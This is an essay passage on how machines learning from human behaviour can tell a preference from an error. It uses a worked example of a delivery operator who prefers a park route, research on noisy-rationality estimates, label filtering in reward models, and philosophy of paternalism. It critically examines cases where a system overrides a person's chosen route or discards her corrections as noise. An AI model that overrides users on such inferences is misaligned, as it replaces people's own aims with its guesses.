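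Nobody knows what these six people really wanted, so Carreno-Medrano and colleagues checked the estimates against the length of each trip and the number of broken rules. People who did worse by these measures generally got lower skill estimates. This is weak support for the estimates, since the machine used much the same measures to make them.

The researchers suggest that a robot could help unskilled people more often and be more cautious about learning from them. But a robot that mistakes an unusual preference for low skill will then interfere more and give less weight to the behaviour that might correct its mistake. The researchers acknowledge that poorly chosen features can spoil estimates of expertise, and Mara's trips are an example of how large the error can be.

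### How a missing feature makes a consistent person look random

Suppose the machine knows both travel times but counts only minutes. Mara knows the times too, and goes by the park on nine trips out of ten because she likes the view. The park takes 2 minutes longer, so the machine's model predicts

P(park) = 1 / (1 + exp(2β))

Since β can't be negative, this probability is highest when β is 0, and even then it is only one half. The best fit is therefore β = 0, which describes someone who chooses a route by tossing a coin. The same machine would assign a β of 1.1 to an operator who crosses the square on nine trips out of ten, even though that operator is no more consistent than Mara.

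Now let the machine count the park as well, and suppose that going that way is worth v minutes to her:

P(park) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (v − 2)))

Any values with β × (v − 2) = 2.2 predict the park on 90% of trips. We can compare the two models by how probable they make her ten trips, in the order she made them:

- with a park feature, 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039;
- with minutes only, 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098.

The model with the park feature fits about 40 times better. Some of the improvement could be luck, because an extra feature never makes the best fit worse. But someone who chose by tossing a coin would have only about a 1% chance of going by the park on nine or more of ten trips. If Mara kept the same pattern for 100 trips, the model with the park feature would fit about 10¹⁶ times better.

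A machine that checked its own predictions could therefore detect that Mara isn't choosing at random, because it predicts five park trips in ten and she makes nine. The mismatch wouldn't show what the machine has left out. A false belief that the square takes 8 minutes also predicts 90%, and so does a habit of missing the turn. Even if the machine correctly attributed her choices to an unmeasured preference, that preference could be for the shade, the quiet or a friend's coffee stall.

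If the machine uses β = 0, it counts only minutes and gives no weight to her choice, so it sends the cart across the square every time.

### Low confidence as a warning

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) also estimates β and the feature weights together, but interprets a low β differently. Bobu and colleagues argue that if a person's behaviour looks unlikely under every set of weights, the robot should treat this as a sign that its features may be inadequate. They call β the robot's "situational confidence". The robot flags a problem when, for every set of weights, the most probable β is below a chosen threshold.

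Researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot could give weight to efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people were asked to protect the laptop, the robot reached the right answer with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot did not measure, it had low confidence in every set of weights.

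The warning failed when people started from a different position. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also happened to keep it away from the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. A measured feature can therefore hide an unmeasured one. If Mara's machine counted left turns and the park route had fewer of them, it might confidently conclude that she dislikes turning left, then send her down dull streets to avoid left turns.

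In another test, the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The robot did measure this distance, but the demonstrations still looked noisy. Its formula added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole movement, so the best path dropped straight down and then ran just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. The robot couldn't confidently infer what they wanted from a single demonstration, but it identified the right feature from all 12 together. People may have been bad at this task, or they may have wanted a smooth, natural movement, which the formula left out.

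The same ambiguity is built into the method that Bobu and colleagues use when people correct a moving robot by pushing it. The robot compares the actual push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed its measured features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which a push can act, and λ is how much people dislike effort. A push with much more force than the robot calculates is necessary produces a low β.

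Suppose two people push in a plane, so k is 2, and λ is 1. The robot measures only the cup's height. The first person wants the cup lower, but clumsily pushes sideways with a force of 12 while pushing down with a force of 5. The second person pushes in exactly the same way because she wants the cup lower and further from her body. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 5 straight down, so for both people

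β = 2 / (2 × (169 − 25)) ≈ 0.007

If either of them had pushed down with a force of 5 and sideways with a force of only 1, β would have been 1. The low value means that the robot can't account for the sideways force. It doesn't distinguish poor control from a wish that the robot has no feature for, because the calculation is identical in both cases.

Bobu and colleagues used the estimates to set how much the robot learns from a correction. They recorded single corrections from another 12 people and found that β was significantly higher when the robot measured the feature a person was trying to change (p = 0.0017). From these recordings, the robot can estimate the probability that one of its features explains a new correction. The lower the probability, the less the robot learns from the correction, and it learns nothing if the probability is zero.

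Twelve people then corrected the robot while it was learning. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new rule led to significantly lower regret than learning fully from every correction (p = 0.001). In the other tasks it made no significant difference. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes. But they didn't give the robot significantly better ratings for understanding how they wanted the task done, which makes sense because the rule only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing.

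The researchers suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification when it shares a task with someone. For a robot that assists a person nearby, they suggest it may be appropriate to dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on. This protects the robot's existing model from clumsy pushes, but someone who wants hot coffee kept away from her body may have to push the arm away on every trip because the robot discards her corrections as noise.

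Adding features would help, but Bobu and colleagues caution that it also makes the warning less sensitive. With more features, the robot is more likely to find some set of weights that roughly fits any single correction, and it may then mistake a missing aim for slight noise. They think only much more input from the person can reveal the problem, because eventually no set of weights will fit all of it.

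### When other people set the standard

A machine that learns from many people can evaluate each of them by comparison with the rest. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that learns a single policy from everyone while estimating how skilled each demonstrator is in different situations. This works well if people are attempting the same thing with varying success, but if they want different things, the method may mistake a difference in taste for a lack of skill.

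We can see how strong this effect might be by giving Mara nine colleagues, who each cross the square on nine trips out of ten. The machine now measures the park as well as minutes, so it isn't missing a feature, but its model gives all ten operators the same reward function and lets only β vary. A reward function that favours the square fits the nine colleagues and gives Mara β = 0, while one that favours the park fits Mara and gives all nine colleagues β = 0. After ten trips each, the data are about 40⁸, or several trillion, times more likely under the first reward function.

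The machine therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to Mara being incompetent. Her trips also stop affecting what it learns about the shared reward, because with β = 0 every reward function predicts them equally well. Under these assumptions, the machine's measure of skill actually measures agreement with the majority. If most of the operators had preferred the park, it would have assigned β = 0 to anyone who crossed the square.

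Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, start from the opposite assumption. They suppose that all the demonstrators are close to optimal at the task but have different ways of doing it, as tennis players all try to win but favour different styles. The reward for strategy i has two parts:

R_i = R_task + α_i × R_strategy,i

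All the strategies share the task reward, and α_i sets how much each strategy's own reward matters. Training penalises large strategy rewards, so the machine tends to put whatever the demonstrators have in common into the task reward.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum that the demonstrators kept upright in 20 different ways, such as leaning it slightly to the left or right. Separating style from task improved the machine's estimates of both. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that treated all the demonstrations as having the same reward. For 16 of the 20 strategies, the learned strategy reward gave its highest score to the matching behaviour. On a harder task, in which a simulated one-legged robot moved forward by hopping or crawling, the task reward correlations were 0.943 with their method and 0.89 with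 the standard one.

Ten people also taught a robot arm to play table tennis by moving it through three strokes: a push, a slice and a topspin. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot could hit 83% of the balls that a machine fed to it. But the researchers told people which stroke to use, labelled the recordings accordingly, and kept only those in which the person returned the ball with a movement that closely resembled the assigned stroke. If someone had returned the ball with an odd stroke of their own, the researchers would have discarded that recording.

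This approach could treat speed as the task Mara shares with her colleagues and give her a personal reward for the park, provided someone had labelled her trips as a separate strategy. The machine would then leave her route alone. It would also do so if she had merely misjudged the square, because it would record her error as a personal style. Chen and colleagues suggest that adding an individual reward to the task reward might be a way to model suboptimal behaviour, so the same part of the formula could represent either a preference or an error.

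Assuming a single shared reward function seems better for beginners who are all learning one well-defined task, while assuming personal rewards seems better for experienced people who have had time to develop their own methods. Designers can't use either approach to find out which group they have, because each approach assumes the answer in advance.

### Cleaning preference labels

Developers of language models face the same choice with far more people. They usually train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will rate highly, and they often try to remove careless or mistaken ratings first. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many ratings might need removing. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples (38.97%) in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of people's preferences between chatbot replies.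 It flagged 47.77% of another collection, SHP, but only 3.58% of a third, HelpSteer.

These figures come from Cleanlab, a software package that looks for labels conflicting with a trained classifier's predictions. A flag therefore shows that a label was hard to predict. This may be because the person clicked the wrong button, because they disagreed with most other people, or because the classifier was poor. Some flags could also come from the format of the data. HH-RLHF records which of two replies someone preferred, whereas Pan and colleagues study models that score replies one at a time. If they gave each reply its own label, a good reply that lost to a slightly better one would count as bad, and the software might flag it even though nobody had made a mistake. The figures therefore don't show that people chose the wrong reply 39% of the time.

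To train a reward model on such data, Pan and colleagues match the labels with the model's predictions and leave the worst matches out. The cost of matching the label r_i on text i with the prediction r̂_j for text j is

cost = (distance in meaning between texts i and j)² + loss(r_i, r̂_j)

The loss is larger when the label and the prediction disagree more. The method matches only a fraction κ of the data, chosen to minimise the total loss. Pan and colleagues set κ to the share of labels that Cleanlab did not flag, so on HH-RLHF this rule would leave out about two in five labels.

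Their theory assumes that texts with similar meanings should receive similar scores. Suppose ten people rate the same reply, nine of them favourably, and the model predicts a 90% chance of a favourable rating. Under the researchers' loss function, each favourable label has a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and the unfavourable one has a loss of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. If κ is 0.9, the method drops the unfavourable label, whether that person clicked the wrong button or found the reply insulting.

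The researchers tested the method by randomly flipping some of the labels in three datasets. On one of them, UltraFeedback, the trained model accounted for 47.4% of the variation in the unaltered test labels with 5% of the training labels flipped, and 46.1% with 20% flipped. The method evidently copes well with random errors. But the researchers treated the original labels as correct, so every flipped label counted as an error, and the test can't show how the method treats people who sincerely hold a minority preference.

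Developers also lose minority judgements when they combine several people's labels by majority vote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half. In 42.6% of the 950 disputed test posts, the labellers disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. That is moderately more than the roughly one third we would expect if disputes were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels.

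People had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which gives some evidence about whether they were careless. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of people who disagreed over "hateful" and "offensive". In 58.2% of the pairs, the words both people highlighted made up at least half of all the words either highlighted. Some people highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. They seem to have noticed the same thing and judged it differently. But Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three labels per post aren't enough to separate different standards from noise, since one person in a two-to-one split may have misread the post.

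A classifier trained on the majority labels agreed with them on 80.1% of the undisputed posts but only 57.9% of the disputed ones. When it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71%. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a "wrong" answer on a disputed post may match the person who was outvoted. The high confidence is more worrying, because a moderator who saw only the classifier's output wouldn't know that people had disagreed.

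Keeping the minority labels in the training data didn't solve the problem. Training on vote proportions made no significant difference to accuracy on disputed posts. The researchers also tried a model with a separate output for each of 106 people. Its confidence on border cases that it got wrong fell to a more appropriate 49.5%, but its accuracy on disputed posts also fell, to 54.5%. The researchers averaged the separate outputs to make each prediction, and they note that this can hide minority views the model has learned. Their results concern one dataset of posts, and they only hypothesise that the same thing happens in chatbot training.

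Filtering and voting remove real errors when people share the same standard and their mistakes are independent of one another. Suppose everyone would agree on a post after careful thought, but each person slips 20% of the time. The majority of three people is then wrong in

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10% of cases, so voting cuts the error roughly in half. Larger groups would do better still. These conditions are plausible when the question has a factual answer, or when the noise comes from equipment rather than from people's judgement.

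Now suppose that nobody slips, but one person in five sincerely holds the opposite view. Any single label still has a 20% chance of differing from the usual one, and if three randomly chosen people label a post, their votes look the same as before. But there are no errors to remove, so each vote only overrules whoever is outnumbered. Developers could begin to tell the two situations apart by recording who gave each label. Random slips would be spread across everyone, while a sincere minority view would keep coming from the same people. But someone who had misunderstood the instructions would also disagree every time, so even a consistent dissenter may be making a mistake.

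## Evidence that tells a preference from an error

Sometimes observing more of the same behaviour can't show whether a person is mistaken or prefers what they chose. An observer can then change something that matters under only one of those explanations, or look at evidence other than the choice itself. There are at least seven ways to do this, and each gives the wrong answer in some cases because it relies on assumptions about how people respond.

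### Supplying the missing information

If Mara goes by the park because she thinks the square takes 8 minutes, then after she is told that it takes 4, she should go by the park on only 10% of trips, with β still at 1.1 per minute. If she already knows the time and values the park at 4 minutes, she learns nothing new and should keep going by the park on 90% of trips.

The machine starts, as before, with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of error. After the message, k trips by the park and m trips across the square change the odds to

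odds of error to preference = 19 × (0.10/0.90)^k × (0.90/0.10)^m

One trip by the park lowers the odds against a preference to about 2.1 to 1, which raises the probability of a preference from 5% to 32%. A second trip raises it to 81%. If Mara's first trip after the message is across the square instead, the probability of a preference falls from 5% to 0.6%.

The machine has to wait for this evidence. After one trip by the park, the square's expected advantage is still 0.68 × 2 − 0.32 × 2 ≈ 0.7 minutes. A machine that acts on expected advantage would override her at that point, so it would never observe the second trip, which would have put the park ahead by 1.2 minutes.

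The calculation also assumes that Mara believes the message. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a mistaken operator dismisses it, perhaps because earlier estimates were wrong, and drives as before. The probability that she then makes two trips in a row by the park is

0.8 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.90² = 0.17

instead of 0.01, and the machine's confidence in a preference reaches only 20%. Watching her for longer hardly helps, because an operator who doesn't believe the message behaves exactly like one who likes the park. The odds can't fall below 19 × 0.2 = 3.8, so the probability of a preference stays below 21% however many trips she makes. Further trips can make a preference the likelier explanation only if the chance of disbelief is below 1 in 19. The engineers could reduce that chance by letting Mara time a crossing herself, or check it by asking how long she expects the next one to take.

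The test can also misclassify a preference as an error. If Mara likes the park but takes the message as a hint from her employer, she may switch to the square, and the machine will count her obedience as a corrected mistake.

### Making the task easier

Information does nothing for an operator who keeps missing the turn into the square. She would go on missing it after hearing the crossing time, so the first test would class her slip as a preference. Her engineers could instead widen the turn or have the cart steer itself through. A slip should then disappear, while a liking for the park should remain. The two tests together predict these shares of trips by the park:

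| Why Mara goes by the park | After hearing the crossing time | With an easier turn | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the square takes 8 minutes | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| She keeps missing the turn | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| She values the park at 4 minutes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With either change alone, one kind of error still looks like a preference. Making both changes at once separates the preference from the errors, but no longer shows which error she was making.

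Making a task easier can change how much effort a choice takes, as well as how well the person carries it out. If Mara has been taking the first route on the list to save effort, she will probably switch when the engineers highlight the faster one, but the switch doesn't show that her earlier choice was a mistake.

According to Harman (2015), people in experiments on the Allais paradox reverse their preferences less often when the gambles are presented differently, for example in a table, but some reversals remain. The reversals that disappear probably came from trouble reading the options. Those that remain could reflect a real attitude to risk or an error that a clearer table doesn't correct.

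### Raising the stakes

People should make fewer careless mistakes when more depends on the choice, while a preference should persist until acting on it means giving up something the person values more. Persistence at high stakes therefore suggests a preference, but Mara's case shows that treating this as a rule can go badly wrong.

Suppose she has an urgent delivery, on which every minute counts three times as much as usual. If she values the park at 4 ordinary minutes, the 2-minute detour now costs her the equivalent of 6. The square is better by 2, so she goes by the park on only 10% of trips. If she wrongly thinks the square takes 8 minutes, she expects the park to save her 2 minutes, which are now worth 6. The formula then gives

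P(park) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.1 × 6)) ≈ 0.999

Higher stakes suppress her real preference and strengthen the effect of her false belief. A machine that followed the obvious rule would misread both.

A machine can still use the test if it works out what each explanation predicts, because 10% and 99.9% are easy to tell apart. The test works as the rule suggests when the fault is inattention, because an operator who usually takes the first route on the list has a reason to compare the routes when the delivery is urgent. When the fault is one of control, urgency could make errors rarer or more common, since an operator in a hurry may concentrate harder or steer worse.

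### Observing other settings

A false belief about the square should affect only the trips on which Mara could cross it, whereas a taste for trees should affect her choices wherever there are trees. The engineers could send her to another district, where a tree-lined road takes 2 minutes longer than a direct street and she knows both times. She should take the tree-lined road on 10% of trips if she had only misjudged the square, and on 90% if she values the trees there as much as those in the park.

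This test fails when a preference depends on a particular place. If Mara goes by the park to pass a friend's coffee stall, she will take the direct street in the new district, and the machine will misclassify her habit at home as an error. The test also fails when someone makes the same error everywhere. An operator who overestimates the traffic on every direct street will take detours wherever she goes, so she will appear to prefer them.

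If people always acted optimally, an observer could resolve much of the ambiguity about their rewards by watching them under every possible set of dynamics. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this doesn't necessarily work for people who may be irrational. Variation between a person's demonstrations can at least give a machine a reason to ask the person about it.

### Watching change with practice

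Feedback should reduce errors but leave settled preferences unchanged. Mara crosses the square on about one trip in ten, and sees each time that it takes 4 minutes. She has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of crossing at least once in 20 trips. If she was mistaken and learns from crossing, she should go by the park much less often afterwards, but if she likes the park, she has no reason to change.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. In one example, a person tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. The observer sees each choice but not how much the person enjoyed it. Most earlier methods assume that the way people choose stays fixed, so the early experiments would count as evidence of what the person wants.

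The researchers consider two assumptions about how the person learns. The first is that the person is a "no-regret" learner, with regret added up over all their choices:

regret after T choices = T × R(best action) − Σ R(action taken)

For a no-regret learner, the average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as T grows. The observer can then simply guess that the person's latest action is the best one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the total reward missed by this rule is at most the person's regret plus 1, when each action earns between 0 and 1.

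The observer can't learn much more than that. In the proof, a person takes the same action every time. This person has no regret whether that action is the only one with any value or all actions are equally good. The choices are identical in both cases, so no method can reliably recover how much the person values the alternatives. A machine that saw Mara take the park route every time could infer that no other route is better for her at present, but not whether she would still want to go that way if repairs made the park route take 12 minutes.

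The second assumption is that the person chooses noisily, with probabilities that depend on a personal estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate becomes accurate over time. Occasional inferior choices then become informative, because the person makes worse ones more rarely. If p(a) is the share of past choices that went to action a, the observer estimates its reward as

R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − average of ln p over all actions)

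plus a constant that is the same for every action. With a 90% share for the park, a 10% share for the square and a β of 1.1, this gives 1 for the park and −1 for the square. The gap is 2, as before. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the error in this estimate. If the person tries every action and never almost gives one up, the average error per step shrinks towards zero, even though the early choices came from someone who didn't yet know what they liked.

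These results are mathematical, and the researchers didn't test them on people. Both assumptions also guarantee that the person's errors eventually fade. If Mara thinks the square is slow and never crosses it, she never finds out otherwise. Her regret grows by 2 minutes on every trip, so she is not a no-regret learner. A machine that assumed she was would treat her always choosing the park as proof that it suits her best. The assumption rules out lasting mistakes before any observation, so it can't be used to discover whether Mara is making one.

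Practice can mislead an observer in other ways too. Mara might start going by the park by mistake and come to enjoy it. Feedback can also leave people with new misconceptions. Harman describes a growing body of research in which people who learn about gambles by playing them make systematically different choices from people who read a description. If a gamble has a 1% chance of winning nothing, someone who plays it 50 times has a 61% chance of never seeing that outcome. If experience makes the gamble more attractive to them, they may know less about it than a beginner who has read the odds.

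### Comparing acts with stated judgements

Under the reflection standard, people should disown a mistake when they see it clearly and stand by a preference. Experimenters have tried this test on the Allais paradox, which uses two pairs of gambles. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* explains that removing an 89% chance of the same prize from both gambles in the first pair produces the second pair. Savage had revised his choices to fit the principle that a shared part should not affect which gamble a person takes. Maurice Allais, the French economist who devised the paradox, thought it reasonable to break the principle.

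In *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices of this kind, then choose again after reading an argument against their first choice. Those who had broken the principle read an argument for following it, and the others read one for breaking it. Breaking the principle was still the most common response afterwards. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and that some reversed their own view after hearing an argument.

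The sample was small, and no money depended on the answers. But pressure to agree with the researchers would have encouraged participants to change their choices. Many kept them anyway, which is some evidence that they meant what they chose. However, some may have kept their choices because they didn't follow the argument.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a result that seems to favour Savage. The researchers first showed 110 people, mostly students, six axioms of rational choice. Coloured circles stood for the gambles, so participants had to judge each axiom as a general rule. They could let the rule make a choice for them or make it themselves, and their payment could depend on that decision. Participants then made 33 choices between actual gambles, which the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule they had selected,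 a screen showed the choices and the rule side by side. The person could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

To measure pressure to agree, the researchers mixed in the opposite of each axiom. Under one of these opposites, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. People selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites only about 11%. But people still broke the axioms they had selected in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for axioms they had not selected, and chance could explain the difference.

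The final stage produced these results:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the gambles | Dropped the rule | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: make the same choice each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if A is best of A, B and C, take A over B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, take A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that both gambles share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
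| Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the gamble with the better chance of exceeding any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of the axioms | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both or made changes that still left a conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as choices that people recognised as mistakes, but they don't claim that every violation is a mistake.

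The 20% in the last row is a rough estimate of how often people change their gambles to suit a rule with no appeal, through pressure, confusion or a habit of following rules. The people who selected such rules may have been unusual, so the researchers also looked at those who had selected both an axiom and its opposite. This group changed their gambles in 40% of conflicts with the axiom and 19% of conflicts with the opposite. Pressure to agree may therefore explain some of the revisions, but probably not most.

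The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest, because many people in both kept choices that broke similar principles. The two independence axioms are the closest to the principle that Slovic and Tversky tested. When their gambles conflicted with these axioms, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed the gambles only about 38% of the time and kept them exactly as they were nearly 60% of the time. For the first three axioms in the table, they changed their gambles about 75% of the time.

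A follow-up experiment with 500 people online gives another reason for caution about the independence axiom. Participants changed their gambles in 31% of conflicts with the axiom and in 31% of conflicts with its opposite. Because they revised equally often to fit a sensible rule and an absurd one, the revisions are poor evidence that people were correcting mistakes, though some may have been.

Differences in design may explain some of what remains. Slovic and Tversky's participants read an argument about the very gambles in front of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already endorsed a general rule, may have wanted to appear consistent with it, and read no argument for breaking it. People are probably also more willing to give up a choice when they can't think of a reason for it. Choosing differently when the same choice comes up twice is hard to defend, but someone who takes the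 certain money in the Allais paradox can say that certainty matters to them.

Unchanged choices can also mislead a machine that treats them all as considered preferences, because people sometimes leave a choice alone when they are tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first chance to revise and 40% at their last, though that rise could be due to chance. In a version that charged people $1 for making their own choice instead of using the rule, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

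Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) use a similar procedure to measure attitudes to risk in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They treat people's first, "untutored" choices as possible mistakes and confront people with those choices to measure more accurately what they want. Other researchers invite people to revise their choices without mentioning any rule. This avoids pressure to agree with the rule, but as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, it gives less reason to think the revised choice is better informed than the original.

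A stated judgement can also be less reliable than the act it contradicts. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein had people choose between two bets and later name a price for each one separately. One bet had the better chance of winning, and the other had the larger prize. People who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other. The researchers' explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win. A machine that took the prices as people's real judgements would conclude that they had chosen the wrong bet, although the method of asking may have distorted the prices. People are also partly blind to their own biases, so asking Mara whether she misjudges crowds may not reveal that she does.

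### Examining the decision process

The steps leading to a choice may show whether it was a preference or an error. Suppose Mara keeps ending up at the park instead of the square. If she is missing the turn into the square, the controls should record her starting to turn, overshooting and correcting. If she prefers the park, she should head for it from the start. This test would misclassify an operator who wants to reach the square but has missed the turn so often that she has given up and drives straight to the park.

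Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the idea with a poker player. She holds two kings, and the five shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. Only the two remaining tens can beat her hand. Her opponent, Bob, could hold any of 990 pairs, so on the cards alone his chance of having both tens is about 0.1%. But he has been playing very confidently. She calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, rather than folding and giving up the money she has already staked.

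The call makes sense if she wants money and judges her chances by the cards. It also makes sense if she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges her chances by his confidence. These goals are exact opposites, since every dollar she wins is a dollar he loses. If the cards are the better guide, she will almost certainly take Bob's money, so calling is a good decision if she wants money but a mistake if she wants him to win. Her behaviour therefore fits either wanting to win and judging her chances correctly, or wanting to lose and misjudging them.

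Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs that the player might be running:

- The greedy program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half.
- The generous program estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

Both programs produce the same call in this hand, but anyone who could read them would know what she wanted.

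To interpret the quantities inside a program, an observer has to know what each one stands for. If a number labelled "chance of winning" actually held the chance of losing, the program that looked greedy would be generous. The patterns in a human player's brain have no labels, so the observer would have to work out what they represent. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we could probably tell what she wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, although this too relies on normative assumptions.

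Evidence about how people make decisions is usually cruder than a program, and often fits several interpretations. In their online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded how long people took to respond when their choices between gambles conflicted with the independence axiom. Those who changed their choices to fit the axiom first clicked after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. Quick responses often indicate a strong preference, so the faster group may have been sure that they wanted to follow the axiom. They may equally have found the gambles difficult and been glad to have a rule to follow. One participant reported switching the choices that "troubled me most".

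Participants also took a test of whether they stop to question an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their gambles in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their gambles in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. If people revised their gambles because they had thought carefully and found a mistake, we might expect the more reflective group to do so more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these are only correlations, but the results make it harder to assume that a person who gives way to a rule has understood it better than one who rejects it.

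## When correcting someone becomes paternalistic

A machine that overrides Mara for her own good is acting paternalistically. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when three conditions hold:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. Y has not consented to it.
3. X's only reason for doing Z is a belief that it will make Y better off or advance Y's interests, values or good.

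If Mara's employer reroutes the cart to save wages, the employer overrides her but isn't being paternalistic, because the change isn't made for her good. The second condition doesn't require Mara to object, so a machine that changes her route without her noticing can still meet it. A machine may not have beliefs or reasons in the ordinary sense, but we can apply the third condition to its designers.

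*Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to also include interfering with how a person makes decisions and acting with indifference to their values. The broader definition suits a machine that measures only minutes, because such a machine ignores Mara's liking for the park rather than opposing it.

### Carrying out a choice and replacing it

A correction can help Mara do what she chose or put something else in its place. Five ways of getting her across the square differ in this respect:

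| What the machine does | What it changes | Paternalistic on Dworkin's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells Mara that the crossing takes 4 minutes | What she knows | No |
| Finishes a turn into the square that she has begun and would miss | The steering, but not the route she chose | No, if she has agreed to such help |
| Lists the square first on her screen | How likely she is to pick it | Disputed |
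| Holds the cart until she confirms that she knows the crossing time | When she can leave | Yes, but briefly |
| Crosses the square although she steered for the park | The route | Yes |

When a machine finishes a turn for a person, it carries out her choice only if it has correctly inferred what she was trying to do. In the Lunar Lander experiment, the machine replaced players' commands, and the players still reported that it carried out their intentions. If the machine had wrongly inferred what they expected to happen, the same replacements would have overridden those intentions.

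Listing the square first is a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein call nudges paternalistic because they aim at the person's good, but Dworkin objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that "benevolent" would describe them just as well, since many nudges don't interfere with anyone's liberty. One proposal is that a nudge limits autonomy if the person would reject its influence once they learned of it, so that it stopped working. Mara might accept a list sorted by travel time but resent one that the machine had arranged to steer her. But Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which telling people about a default option, and why it was there, did not weaken its effect.

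Holding the cart follows an example from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and we can't warn him because we don't speak his language. A "soft" paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows the bridge is damaged. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go, but a "hard" paternalist may keep holding him.

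Dworkin also separates interference with means from interference with ends. A "weak" paternalist would make people wear seatbelts if they really prefer safety to convenience. A "strong" paternalist would also make a motorcyclist wear a helmet when he prefers the wind in his hair, because the paternalist thinks this preference is mistaken.

Reward learning is supposed to support only weak paternalism, which corrects how people pursue their aims but not the aims themselves, because the machine learns those aims from the person. When the machine mistakes a preference for an error, it exceeds that limit without anyone intending it. Suppose it sends Mara across the square because it infers that she wants speed. If she wants the view, the machine has overruled her aim while trying to correct only her means.

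### The case for correction

The argument for letting a machine correct someone has four premises:

1. The act fails the person's own aims.
2. The machine can know this.
3. Intervening serves those aims better than leaving the person alone.
4. Intervening has no cost of its own.

If all four are true, a machine that does nothing leaves the person worse off for no reason.

An objection to the claim that people fail their own aims comes from Mill, who thought a person's way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, not because it is best in itself. On this view, going by the park could be right for Mara simply because she decided on it. But some acts defeat the person's own purpose. Dworkin describes someone who jumps from a window expecting to float to the ground. We may restrain this person without questioning anything they value. Someone who jumps because they think it important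 to be spontaneous has made no such factual mistake, and a weak paternalist has to let them jump.

The premise is therefore true of some acts, but it is false for people like Joe, who may have no settled view about cake and fruit. It may also be false when someone cares about how they reach a goal. For example, an operator may want to find her own way through the city.

### Judging what someone else wants

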